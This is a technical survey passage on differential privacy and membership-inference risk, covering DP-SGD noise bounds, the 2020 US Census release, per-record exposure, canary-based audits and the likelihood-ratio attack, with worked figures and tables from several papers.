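The extra noise reduced accuracy modestly. Using the exact σ instead of the formula's raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and by 2.4 points for a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For a language model, the gain was 1.6 points when fine-tuned on SST-2 and 0.4 points when fine-tuned on news articles. A developer comparing many training schedules could reasonably use the formula to narrow them down and run the exact search only for the final one.

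### Attacks on the trained models

Ertan and van Dijk tested how close a real attack comes to these limits. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the settings of the example. The target was a picture of a cat labeled "deer", since an image that contradicts the rest of the data should affect the model more. They trained 150 pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included this image. The attacker saw one model and judged membership by how strongly it preferred "deer" to every other label. They set the attack's threshold beforehand, using eight separate pairs.

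The attack was right 51.3% of the time. It guessed "member" for 104 of the 150 models trained with the image and 100 of the 150 trained without it, an advantage of about 0.03. Adding the image raised the score on average, but the score's standard deviation across training runs was 62 times that increase, and the attacker saw only one model. An attack with another kind of unusual image did no better.

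The gap might exist because the worst case never occurs in training, so another experiment used a model built to come close to it. The model has 16 parameters, and the target's gradient is the same at every step, whatever the model has learned. Most steps contain no records and only add noise. The final model is then the sum of the target's contributions and the noise, and the best attack has a known formula.

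| Model | σ | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mislabelled cat | 1.737 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.513 |
| ResNet-18, second image | 1.737 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.510 |
| Linear model, 125 epochs | 5.039 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Linear model, 125 epochs | 3.994 | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Linear model, 125 epochs | 1.561 | 0.70 | 0.637 | 0.613 |

The measured 0.552 is above the exact limit of 0.550 only by chance, as its standard error is 0.009. The linear model shows that training can nearly reach the limit, so nobody can lower the limit without assumptions about the model or the attacker. This result is weak evidence about ordinary neural networks, where the limit may be far too pessimistic. The attacks on ResNet-18 don't show whether it is, because a better attack may exist.

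### A better limit at low false-positive rates

An advantage of 0.10 alone allows an attacker to catch 10.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The chi-square divergence gives a much lower limit at no extra cost. Let φ be the probability that a test answers "member" for a given output. The test's TPR minus its FPR is the covariance, when the record is absent, between φ and the probability ratio. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The ratio has a standard deviation of √c, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of α, has one of at most √(α(1 − α)). Therefore

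TPR ≤ α + √(c · α(1 − α))

The table compares this limit with the true maximum for 10 epochs of 100 steps at the exact σ of 1.426.

| False-positive rate | Best possible TPR | Limit from chi-square | Limit from the advantage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.91% | 10.1% |

Across all nine combinations of steps and epochs, the chi-square limit on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was at most 0.0092, compared with 0.101 from the advantage alone. The chi-square limit is still about four times the true value, but it rules out training that behaves like the clear-text mechanism, which the advantage alone can't do.

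### Earlier bounds for DP-SGD

Mahloujifar and colleagues had already analysed the advantage of DP-SGD with independent sampling in 2022. Besides calculating it directly, they gave a simpler bound based on Pinsker's inequality, which limits the advantage to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the average privacy loss. Accountants based on Rényi divergences can bound this divergence from above, so no new software is needed. The bound is uninformative when the divergence exceeds 2, because it is then above 1, the largest possible advantage.

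Ertan and van Dijk apply this approach to random allocation using the Rényi divergence of order 2, which has a simple formula. In the example of 10 epochs of 100 steps, this approach gives an advantage of at most 0.14, while their own formula gives 0.10. Reaching a target of 0.10 takes 25% to 39% more noise with this approach than with their own formula.

Cherubin and co-authors published closed-form bounds for DP-SGD in 2024. According to Ertan and van Dijk, these bounds cover independent sampling and an attacker who sees every intermediate model, and they hold up to an error term. The random-allocation formula has no error term and holds for any number of steps and epochs, but it applies to a different way of forming batches, so neither result replaces the other.

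### How little noise is possible

These calculations show that a given amount of noise is enough. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (January 2026), Ertan and van Dijk asked how much is necessary. They measure privacy by *separation*, the largest distance between the trade-off curve and the line of random guessing. The advantage is the largest vertical gap between the two. Because the line slopes at 45 degrees, the separation is the advantage divided by √2, so an advantage of 0.10 is a separation of 0.071.

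They study one epoch in which the algorithm shuffles the data and splits it into M batches. In terms of the advantage, they prove that at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or advantage ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The reason is easiest to see with an attacker who answers "member" if the largest of the M numbers exceeds √(2 ln M). Without the record, the largest number exceeds this threshold in at most a fraction 1/√(4π ln M) of runs, or 13% for 100 steps. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the record shifts its number by more than the threshold, so that number exceeds the threshold at least half of the time. When it doesn't, another number may still do so by chance. The attacker's TPR is therefore at least about one half plus half his FPR, and subtracting the FPR gives the bound.

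With 100 steps, any σ below 0.33 gives an advantage of at least 0.43. With a million steps, the threshold for σ is still 0.19, because the logarithm grows so slowly. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD can't combine strong worst-case privacy with high accuracy. The inequality rules out very small amounts of noise but doesn't involve accuracy, so this conclusion depends on their experiments, which found that noise at this level already makes models considerably less accurate. They extend the inequality to independent sampling, up to a constant factor, but not to several epochs.

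The lower bound limits how far the random-allocation formula's σ can exceed the smallest sufficient σ. For one epoch of 100 steps and a target advantage of 0.10, the formula gives σ = 0.79 and the lower bound is 0.33, so the smallest sufficient σ lies between them. As M grows, the ratio of the formula's σ to the lower bound approaches √2 for any fixed target below one half, so for large M the formula's σ is at most about 41% larger than necessary.

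Ertan and van Dijk state that separation is "not a DP metric" because no composition theorem exists for it. They use it to describe a finished trade-off curve and track privacy with the curve itself. Ghazi and Issa's worst-case composition rule for the advantage would also apply to separation, but it is far too pessimistic for thousands of steps of Gaussian noise.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

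All of these figures depend on the definition of neighbouring datasets. In DP-SGD, adding or removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping limit C, while replacing one can change it by as much as 2C. Ertan and van Dijk point out that a guarantee for replacement therefore needs twice the noise.

Both of their papers use a third convention, *zero-out*, which replaces the real record with a "ghost" record whose gradient is zero. The sum again changes by at most C, and because the number of records stays the same, the allocation of records to steps is identical in both datasets.

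At a fixed amount of noise, the advantage is higher under replacement than under add-remove. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that their conversion, which doubles the add-remove figure, stays tight if training uses no subsampling. For Gaussian noise, this is approximately true only when the advantage is small. Replacement doubles μ, so an add-remove advantage of 0.383 at μ = 1 becomes 0.683 at μ = 2, whereas the conversion gives 0.766. They leave the tight bound with subsampling as an open question. In the random-allocation example, doubling raises the limit on advantage from 0.10 to 0.20 and the highest accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60.

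Adding and removing also differ from each other when batches are random samples. At each step the record is absent from the batch with probability 1 − p, so every output is at least 1 − p times as likely with the record as without it. A single step can thus provide strong evidence that someone is a member but only weak evidence that they are not. Accountants analyse the two directions separately. The total variation distance is the same in both, so the choice of direction affects the TPR at a low false-positive rate but not the advantage. Kulynych and colleagues therefore combine the two curves into a symmetric one before reading off a TPR.

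Ertan and van Dijk note that if a person contributes k training examples, the limit on the advantage is k times the limit for one example, so with four images a limit of 0.10 becomes 0.40.

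## The 2020 US Census release: when membership is not a coin flip

Nearly every US resident is in the census, so nobody needs an attack to find out whether a given resident is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses a national census as its example of a dataset where membership is no secret. People may still want to hide their answers, such as their race or who lives with them. An attacker trying to learn one of these answers rarely starts from even odds. Before seeing any statistics, he might have a 1% or a 90% chance of guessing it.

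The advantage still matters here, because it also limits how much the published statistics can improve an attacker's guess. Kulynych and colleagues proved this in their 2025 paper and applied it to the state-level statistics, for which ε is 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

### The noise in the state statistics

The Census Bureau added noise to its counts at eight geographic levels, from the whole country down to the block. Each level has ten queries, and the noise is a whole-number version of Gaussian noise (Su, Su and Wang, 2024, *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*). The noise variance for the states is 5.00.

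If adding one person changes each query by 1, a single query has μ = 1/√5 = 0.447. Ten queries multiply μ by √10, to 1.414. The Gaussian formula then gives an advantage of 0.520.

### Success, baseline and gain

Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except Maria's. He also has a rough idea of what her record might contain, in the form of a probability for each possibility. This is his *prior*. The chance that his best guess is right before he sees the statistics is his *baseline*. Kulynych and colleagues consider three things he might try to do:

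- In attribute inference, he guesses one of Maria's answers. His baseline is the probability of the likeliest answer.
- In reconstruction, he guesses her whole record, or comes close enough by some chosen measure of error. His baseline is the chance that the best fixed guess is close enough.
- In singling out, he gives a description that fits Maria's record and nobody else's. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim developed this idea from European data protection law. The description must be rare, fitting a random record from his prior with probability at most w, and his baseline is then at most w.

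The same limits apply to all three:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

gain ≤ 1 − f(baseline) − baseline

The *gain* is the success rate minus the baseline, and f is the trade-off function. The gain is at most the vertical gap between the perfect-privacy line and the trade-off curve where the false-positive rate equals the baseline. The advantage is the largest such gap, so it limits the gain for every baseline.

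The proof turns the attack into a membership test. Take one possible record for Maria, and let the test answer "member" whenever the attacker's guess is right for that record. The test's TPR is his success rate when the record is in the data. Its FPR is how often he would be right if the record were not there. The trade-off function therefore gives

success with the record ≤ 1 − f(success without the record)

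We now average both sides over the possible records, weighted by the prior. Because 1 − f is concave, the average of its values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side then contains the attacker's average success when the output does not depend on Maria's record. This average is at most his baseline, since such an output can't help him guess her record. Because 1 − f never decreases, replacing the average with the baseline preserves the inequality. The proof also works under the replace-one convention, with another fixed record in place of Maria's.

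The general limit on an attacker's success can be loose. Suppose Maria's record is one of two equally likely candidates, and a Gaussian mechanism has μ = 1 for replacing one with the other. The general limit is 84%, but the best attacker is right only 69% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter limit for two candidates, and conjecture that the general limit is exact in some settings.

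### Three answers for the same release

Kulynych and colleagues compare three limits on the worst-case gain from the state-level statistics. The tight bound from ε and δ allows a gain of more than 99 percentage points. A Rényi divergence method by Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes gives 73 points. The trade-off function gives the advantage itself, which is 52 points.

The figure of 73 is easy to reproduce. With ρ as the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, the Rényi method limits success to

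exp(−(√ln(1/baseline) − √ρ)²)

for baselines below e^(−ρ), and gives no useful limit above that. For the state-level release ρ is 1. The table shows how the answers vary with the baseline.

| Baseline | Highest success (trade-off function) | Gain, trade-off function | Gain, Rényi method | Gain, ε and δ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 1.05 points | 1.6 points | 99.99 points |
| 1% | 18% | 17 points | 26 points | 99 points |
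| 10% | 55% | 45 points | 67 points | 90 points |
| 24% | 76% | 52 points | 72 points | 76 points |
| 50% | 92% | 42 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 99.6% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The trade-off function allows the largest gain at a baseline of 24%, roughly that of someone guessing among four equally likely answers. An attacker who starts there could end up right 76% of the time. An attacker with a baseline of 90% can't gain more than 10 percentage points from any release, however little noise it contains. At a baseline of 0.01%, a gain of only about one point makes an attacker about a hundred times as likely to be right.

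The choice of method also affects how much data an organisation can release. Kulynych and colleagues consider a database that answers statistical queries with Laplace noise, at ε = 0.2 per query. If the gain must stay below 20 percentage points for an attacker with a baseline of 10%, their bound allows 15 queries, while the standard accounting allows 5.

### The figure for a rare condition

The introduction to the same paper gives a much more reassuring number, a gain below 0.001 percentage points for an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. The 2020 census didn't ask about health, so the condition stands in for any rare answer. The introduction doesn't state the baseline, and the census section doesn't derive the number.

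The paper defines the baseline for attribute inference as the probability of the most likely answer. Here that is "doesn't have the condition", so the baseline is 99.99%. The Gaussian formula then gives a gain of up to 0.01 points, ten times the stated figure. The stated figure would be right if 0.001 were a probability instead of percentage points, so this may be a units error. A baseline of 0.01% would allow a gain of up to 1.05 points, but that baseline applies to guessing among 10,000 equally likely answers, which is a different problem.

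The stated figure does hold for a yes-or-no question if one uses the tighter limit for two candidates. If the rarer answer has probability π, the gain is at most

π · δ(ln((1 − π)/π))

where δ is the privacy profile for replacing one record by another. With π = ½ this is half of δ(0), or half the advantage, as in the coin-toss game. Replacing a record at most doubles μ, to 2.83 for the state-level release. For π = 0.0001, the profile at ε = 9.21 is 0.018, so the gain is at most 0.0002 percentage points.

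This tiny number is a poor measure of the risk to people who have the condition. An attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attack can improve his accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points. But he could answer "yes" only when the evidence is strong, so that he wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the people without the condition. If μ really is 2.83, he would then identify 19% of the people who have it, and 16% of the people he flagged would have it, compared with 0.01% of people picked at random.

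Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by choosing a baseline that is too low. The example shows that a very high baseline can have the same effect.

### The other levels and the "unused" budget

The state-level figures cover only part of the release, because each person is counted at all eight levels. The noise variances listed by Su and colleagues give an advantage of 0.15 for the national statistics, 0.31 for the counties and 0.06 for the blocks. For all eight levels together, μ is 2.70, the value that Gomez and colleagues found for TopDown, and the advantage is 0.82. The combined advantage is more relevant to a resident, since an attacker can use every table.

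Su and colleagues found that the release's true privacy guarantee is better than the published one, answering a question the Bureau itself had posed. At δ = 10⁻¹¹, the Bureau's method gives ε = 11.07 for the states, while Su and colleagues' more exact calculation gives 10.13. They conclude that 8.5% of the state-level privacy budget is unused, and that the Bureau could have reduced the noise variance from 5.00 to 4.25 without exceeding its published ε. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) likewise attributes unnecessary noise in the census to loose accounting.

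The more exact calculation doesn't change what an attacker can do, but reducing the noise would. Lowering the variance to 4.25 would raise μ from 1.41 to 1.53 and the advantage from 0.52 to 0.56. Some of the noise is unnecessary, and some of the budget unused, only if the Bureau promised the published ε rather than the protection that people actually received.

The file that states use to redraw voting districts had a separate budget, and its published guarantee of ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ looks even weaker. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, note that this pair places almost no limit on a membership test. They propose choosing a false-positive rate and reporting the pure ε that gives the same limit on the true-positive rate as the original guarantee. For the redistricting file, that ε is 4.25 at a false-positive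 rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%.

These numbers describe the guarantee better than 19.61 does, but they are easy to misread as reassuring. With a pure ε of 4.25, an attacker could identify up to 70% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the other two values, the limits are 95% and 96%.

### A one per cent chance of membership

When membership is a secret, the reliability of the attacker's verdict depends on his prior. Suppose the clinic publishes its count of patients over sixty with Gaussian noise and μ = 1, and the attacker believes each person he tests has a 1% chance of being a patient. Suppose also that he runs 100,000 such tests, 1,000 of them on patients.

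| Test | Patients he calls "member" | Others he calls "member" | Share of "member" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, FPR 30.9% | 691 of 1,000 | 30,545 of 99,000 | 2.2% |
| Strict test, FPR 0.1% | 18 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 16% |

The balanced test has the full advantage of 0.383, and it would be the most accurate test if half of the people were patients. With so few patients, its false alarms far outnumber its correct "member" verdicts. The strict test has an advantage of only 0.017, but its "member" verdicts are seven times as likely to be right as the balanced test's. Neither test is more accurate than answering "not a member" every time, which is right 99% of the time.

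Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

odds after the verdict = odds before × TPR/FPR

The strict test has a TPR/FPR of about 18, so a "member" verdict raises odds of 1 to 99 to roughly 18 to 99. The mechanism limits TPR/FPR, but the prior odds depend on what else the attacker knows. If he has seen Maria near the clinic and thinks she is as likely to be a patient as not, a "member" verdict from the same test is right 95% of the time.

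### Are membership attacks a realistic threat?

Jebreel and colleagues think that researchers exaggerate the threat. They list five conditions that an attack on a predictive model must meet before it counts as a genuine danger:

- The data must allow a sensitive fact to leak.
- The model must not be badly overfitted. They allow a gap of up to 10 percentage points between its accuracy on training data and on new data.
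- The model's accuracy must be within 5% of the best available, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
- The attack must be reliable. It must identify some members with almost no false positives, and at least 95% of its "member" verdicts must be right when only 10% of candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable. Training several extra models just to attack one makes it expensive.

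They reviewed the most influential attacks on neural-network classifiers and concluded that none poses a real threat under these conditions. In their view, developers who use membership attacks as their main measure of risk add too much noise and lose accuracy without any benefit.

The reliability condition requires TPR/FPR to be at least 171. No test can meet it against a mechanism with pure ε below 5.1, because the ratio cannot exceed e^ε. Against Gaussian noise with μ = 1, a test can reach 171, but it would identify only about four in every million members.

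Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership can't reveal a new attribute with certainty. If the data cover only part of a population, someone else with the same known characteristics may be the real member, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This is a good argument for shopping records or a national census. It is weaker for a clinic's patient list, where membership itself is sensitive, as they acknowledge. Their demand for near certainty is also questionable, because an employer who learns that an applicant's chance of having a disease has risen from 1% to 16% may turn the applicant down without proof.

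Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that nobody can limit in advance what an attacker knows, so they assume an attacker who has every other record. A review of existing attacks can't replace this assumption, because it shows only how well those attacks work with the knowledge their designers gave them.

The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 statistics with older methods. Su and colleagues recount that researchers later used the published tables to reconstruct the records of 46.5% of the population. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a post on a website about differential privacy, describes the 2010 protection as roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses, and defends the Bureau's switch to differential privacy as the correct response.

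The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jebreel and colleagues ask how often today's attackers would be right, which depends on a realistic prior. An organisation that publishes data can't withdraw it when an attacker learns something new, so it needs a limit that holds for any prior. The trade-off function provides this limit, and anyone assessing a particular attacker can then add a prior with Bayes' rule. Realistic priors are therefore useful for explaining a guarantee but risky for choosing how much noise to add.

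### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, object to a different part of the calculation, the baseline. An attacker often knows something about his target, such as her surname, and a success rate mixes this knowledge with what he learns from the release. They propose to measure *reconstruction advantage* instead:

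success when the target's record is in the data − success when another random record is there instead

The attacker has the same knowledge about the target in both cases, so any success due to that knowledge cancels out of the reconstruction advantage. In one test, the attacker ignored the published output and used a separate model to guess a person's race from other census answers. He was right 81% of the time, but his reconstruction advantage was 0.

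Reconstruction advantage is provably at most the membership advantage times 1 − κ, where κ is the probability that two random draws from the prior give the same record. With two equally likely candidates, as in Yeom's experiment, κ is 1/2, so the limit is half the membership advantage. When κ is close to 0, the limit is almost the full membership advantage. The limit holds whatever the attacker knows about the target.

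Guerra-Balboa and colleagues criticize two earlier limits on the success of reconstruction. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes gave the baseline times e^ε, and Hayes, Balle and Saeed Mahloujifar gave 1 − f(baseline). In both, the baseline is the success rate of an attacker who knows nothing specific about his target. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested their criticism on models trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, where the attacker had to work out which of eight images was in the training data, giving him a baseline of 12.5%. When he also knew which digit the image showed, or had the image itself, his success exceeded the supposed limit.

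The second formula is the same as that of Kulynych and colleagues, and their theorem has the same restriction, because the attackers in its formal definitions see only the output. But the argument behind the theorem still holds if the baseline includes what the attacker knows. For the state-level census statistics, the formula limits an attacker with a baseline of 24% to a success rate of 76%. An attacker who knows enough about Maria's neighbourhood to be right 60% of the time might reach 95% once he sees the statistics. That is above 76%, but it is the formula's limit for a baseline of 60%. Neither gain exceeds 52 points, the most the formula allows for any baseline.

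Assuming that the attacker knows little reduces the noise required. In one example, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues train a model for 100 steps on the full dataset, with ten equally likely candidates for the target's record, and want a reconstruction advantage of at most 0.1. A noise multiplier of 22 is enough if the attacker has no specific knowledge of the target, but their limit that holds whatever the attacker knows requires 36. When the attacker's prior is unknown, they consider this worst-case limit the only safe choice.

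## Estimating the advantage for one training record

So far, "advantage" has meant the worst case over all datasets and records. Maria may care more about the advantage against her own record, among the records the clinic actually holds. Researchers also use "advantage" for that number and for an average over many people.

- The *worst-case advantage* is the largest value over all neighbouring datasets.
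- The *average advantage* is the quantity that Yeom and colleagues defined, where chance picks both the training data and the record under attack.
- The *per-record advantage* belongs to one named record and one fixed set of other records.

The advantage for one record can't exceed the worst case, but it can be far above the average. Suppose 1,000 people might be in a clinic's patient dataset, and an attacker who tests one of them at random has an average advantage of 0.01. The advantage could be 0.01 for every person. The average would also be 0.01 if the mechanism always revealed whether ten of them, such as the clinic's employees, were patients and revealed nothing about the other 990. The advantage would then be 1 for those ten and 0 for everyone else.

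Measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate helps only a little if the rate is still computed over everyone together. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker identifies 0.11% of members in the first case and about 1.1% in the second (assuming Gaussian noise). A rate of 1.1% still seems harmless, even though ten people in the second case have no privacy at all.

### How averages hide the most exposed records

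Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give an extreme example of a "defence" that outputs 1 if one chosen record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. If an auditor pools N records, no attack can have a TPR more than 1/N above its FPR. The auditor can therefore make the defence look as private as they like by adding records it does not leak.

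Real models have the same problem in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The usual evaluation, which attacks all the photographs at once, identified 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then counted the attack's errors across the models for each photograph separately. The true-positive rate was 99.9% for the most exposed photograph, but averaged only 63% over the 500 most exposed. The most exposed photographs included people labelled "truck", a ship on land and an aeroplane without wings.

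Few auditors can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues suggest adding *canaries* to the training data, which are records that should be about as exposed as the most exposed real one. With 500 randomly mislabelled photographs as canaries, 64 models were enough to come close to the attack's error rates on the most exposed real photograph.

They used this method on five ways of training a classifier that come without a formal guarantee:

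- HAMP makes the model less confident and scrambles the confidence scores that it outputs.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate, for each record, only the models that never saw it.
- Self-supervised learning finds useful image features without looking at labels, and then adds a simple classifier. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
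- Data-free distillation (DFKD) trains the final model only on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the help of a first model.

The table shows the attacker's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, first for ordinary photographs under the standard attack and then for canaries under an attack adapted to the defence. It also includes three models trained with DP-SGD.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | TPR, ordinary photographs | TPR, canaries |
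|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

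DFKD looks like the safest of the five defences on ordinary photographs but is nearly the worst on canaries. The most exposed records also differ from one defence to the next. Self-supervised learning ignores labels, so mislabelled photographs are no more exposed than others, and Aerni and colleagues used images from a different collection as canaries instead. SELENA protects a mislabelled photograph well unless the training data contain a near-copy of it, through which the final model learns the wrong label. The attack reached only about 50% because each near-copy was present in half of the runs, and it reached 99.7% when the copies were always present.

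The jump between the last two columns comes partly from averaging and, for some defences, partly from a change in the attack. HAMP doesn't change the predicted label, so the adapted attack checks whether the model correctly labels 18 shifted and flipped copies of a photograph. Switching to this attack nearly tripled the true-positive rate on ordinary photographs. Canaries are also artificial, and Aerni and colleagues compared them with the most exposed real photograph only for models without a defence.

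The DP-SGD rows are further evidence that one mechanism can have very different advantages depending on the definition. The medium-accuracy version has an ε above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version an ε above 10⁸. At these values, the ε bound on worst-case advantage is effectively 1, yet the attack detected 2.7% and 9.5% of canaries, respectively.

### Why one record leaks more than another

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculate how much publishing an average exposes a single record. Their attacker knows the record and the population it comes from, but not the other people in the data. The experimenter draws a dataset from the population, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to replace one of its records with the target's.

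Suppose a clinic publishes the average length of stay of 100 patients, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 0.3 days. In the population, stays average 10 days with a standard deviation of 4 days. The average of 100 random stays has a standard deviation of 4/√100 = 0.4 days. Adding the noise raises the standard deviation of the published number to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 days.

A patient who stayed 14 days moves the expected average by 4/100 = 0.04 days. This is 0.08 standard deviations, so the Gaussian formula gives an advantage of 0.032. A patient who stayed 50 days moves the average by 0.4 days, or 0.8 standard deviations, and the advantage is 0.311.

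Azize and Basu's general formula gives the same numbers. It defines a *leakage score*, the square of this shift in standard deviations:

score = (1/n) · Σ (record's value − population mean)² / (σ² + γ²)

The sum runs over the attributes that the clinic averages, σ is each attribute's standard deviation in the population, and γ, here 3 days, is the noise's standard deviation times √n. For the patient who stayed 14 days, the score is 16/(100 × 25) = 0.0064, which is 0.08². Without noise, the sum is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a record lies from the centre of the population in units of the population's spread.

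An attacker who already knows the other 99 stays does better, because only the noise then hides the target's stay. The last column of the table assumes that the alternative to the target is a patient who stayed 10 days.

| Length of stay | Exact average, other stays unknown | Noisy average, other stays unknown | Noisy average, other stays known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
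| 50 days | 0.383 | 0.311 | 0.495 |

The last column gives per-record advantages in the strict sense. If the clinic clips stays to between 1 and 61 days, the worst-case advantage is 0.683, which occurs when a 61-day stay replaces a 1-day stay. If stays are roughly normally distributed, the average advantage for a random patient is about 0.025 when the attacker doesn't know the other patients in the data.

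Azize and Basu's claim that even the exact average has an "inherent" privacy level holds only against an attacker who doesn't know the other patients' stays. An attacker who knows the other 99 stays can subtract them from the exact total and has an advantage of 1.

The formula for random sampling can overestimate the advantage. If the clinic averages only a random fraction ρ of its patients, the formula multiplies the score by ρ. The 50-day patient has a score of 1 without noise, so with ρ = 0.1 the formula gives an advantage of 0.126. Her true advantage is about 0.09 and can't exceed 0.1, because nine times out of ten her record is not in the sample and the published average doesn't depend on it. The error arises because the formula treats each attribute separately, whereas the clinic samples a patient's whole record or none of it. The error disappears for very small scores.

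People with ordinary records become exposed when a release covers many attributes, because the score is a sum over attributes. The average score is roughly the number of attributes divided by the number of records. In one of Azize and Basu's simulations, with 1,000 records and 5,000 yes-or-no attributes, a typical record has a score of 5, giving an advantage of 0.74. The easiest target had the rarer answer for every attribute, and the hardest had the more common one. The measured error rates followed the formula closely even for the hardest target.

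Each training step of DP-SGD uses a noisy average of clipped gradients, so a record with an unusual gradient is more exposed. This is why mislabelled photographs make good canaries.

### Records that a model fits badly

Unlike an average, a model that predicts one attribute from the others treats attributes differently. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) analyse linear regression, which fits an outcome as a weighted sum of attributes. They prove that a record's exposure depends on its *leverage* and its residual, as well as the size of the dataset and the amount of scatter. Leverage is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the record's attributes from the population's centre, and the residual is the distance between its outcome and what the true relationship predicts.

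Including a record pulls the fitted model towards it, which reduces the model's error on that record. With n records and p weights, the squared error falls on average by about

2 · residual² · leverage / (n − p)

An attacker who sees only this error has to detect the fall against the random variation that comes from the other records. If the residual is not too small, Dorseuil and colleagues' distributions imply a separation of about

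(|residual| / σ) · √(leverage / (n − p))

standard deviations, where σ is now the usual size of a residual. Take n − p = 400. A record with a leverage of 1 and a typical residual has a separation of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.02. With a leverage of 4 and a residual three times the usual size, the separation is 0.3 and the advantage is 0.12. But if that record lies exactly on the true line, its advantage is only about 0.005. A patient with a rare combination of attributes is fairly safe from this attacker as long as her outcome is what anyone would have predicted.

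Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer of a neural network, which is usually linear. Their score needs only one trained model, and it identified the most exposed records better than loss or gradient size did. The score ranks records but does not bound the advantage on any of them. Removing the top-ranked records does not solve the problem, since earlier work found that other records then become exposed.

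### More examples per class

Both formulas contain a factor of 1/√n, so larger datasets protect everyone, though slowly. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They started from networks trained on other data and fine-tuned them on small datasets without differential privacy. At a fixed false-positive rate,

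log(TPR − FPR) = −β_S · log S − β₀

where S is the number of training examples per class and β_S and β₀ are constants. For a simplified classifier, which compares an image with the average of each class, they proved that β_S is ½. Four times as many examples then halve the gap.

Under this rule, a record with an advantage of 0.383 at 100 examples per class would need about 160,000 per class to bring its advantage down to 0.01. In the experiments, the exposure of the most exposed record fell more slowly than the average, and Tobaben and colleagues concluded that protecting such records would take an extremely large dataset. They also warn that the rule may fail for large networks trained from scratch, where a record's effect on its own score may not shrink to zero.

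### The likelihood-ratio attack

No formula gives the exposure of a record in a large neural network, so auditors estimate it by experiment. Their usual tool is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. For one record it works like this:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack. Each uses a random half of the data, so about half of the models include the record.
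2. He reads off the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This conversion spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and the results roughly follow a bell curve.
3. He calculates the mean and standard deviation of these scores for the models with the record ("in") and the models without it ("out"), which gives him two fitted normal distributions.
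4. He calculates the same score for the model under attack and divides its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution. He answers "member" if the ratio is above a threshold.

The fitted distributions also give a single measure of how exposed the record is, the separation score:

s = |mean_in − mean_out| / (sd_in + sd_out)

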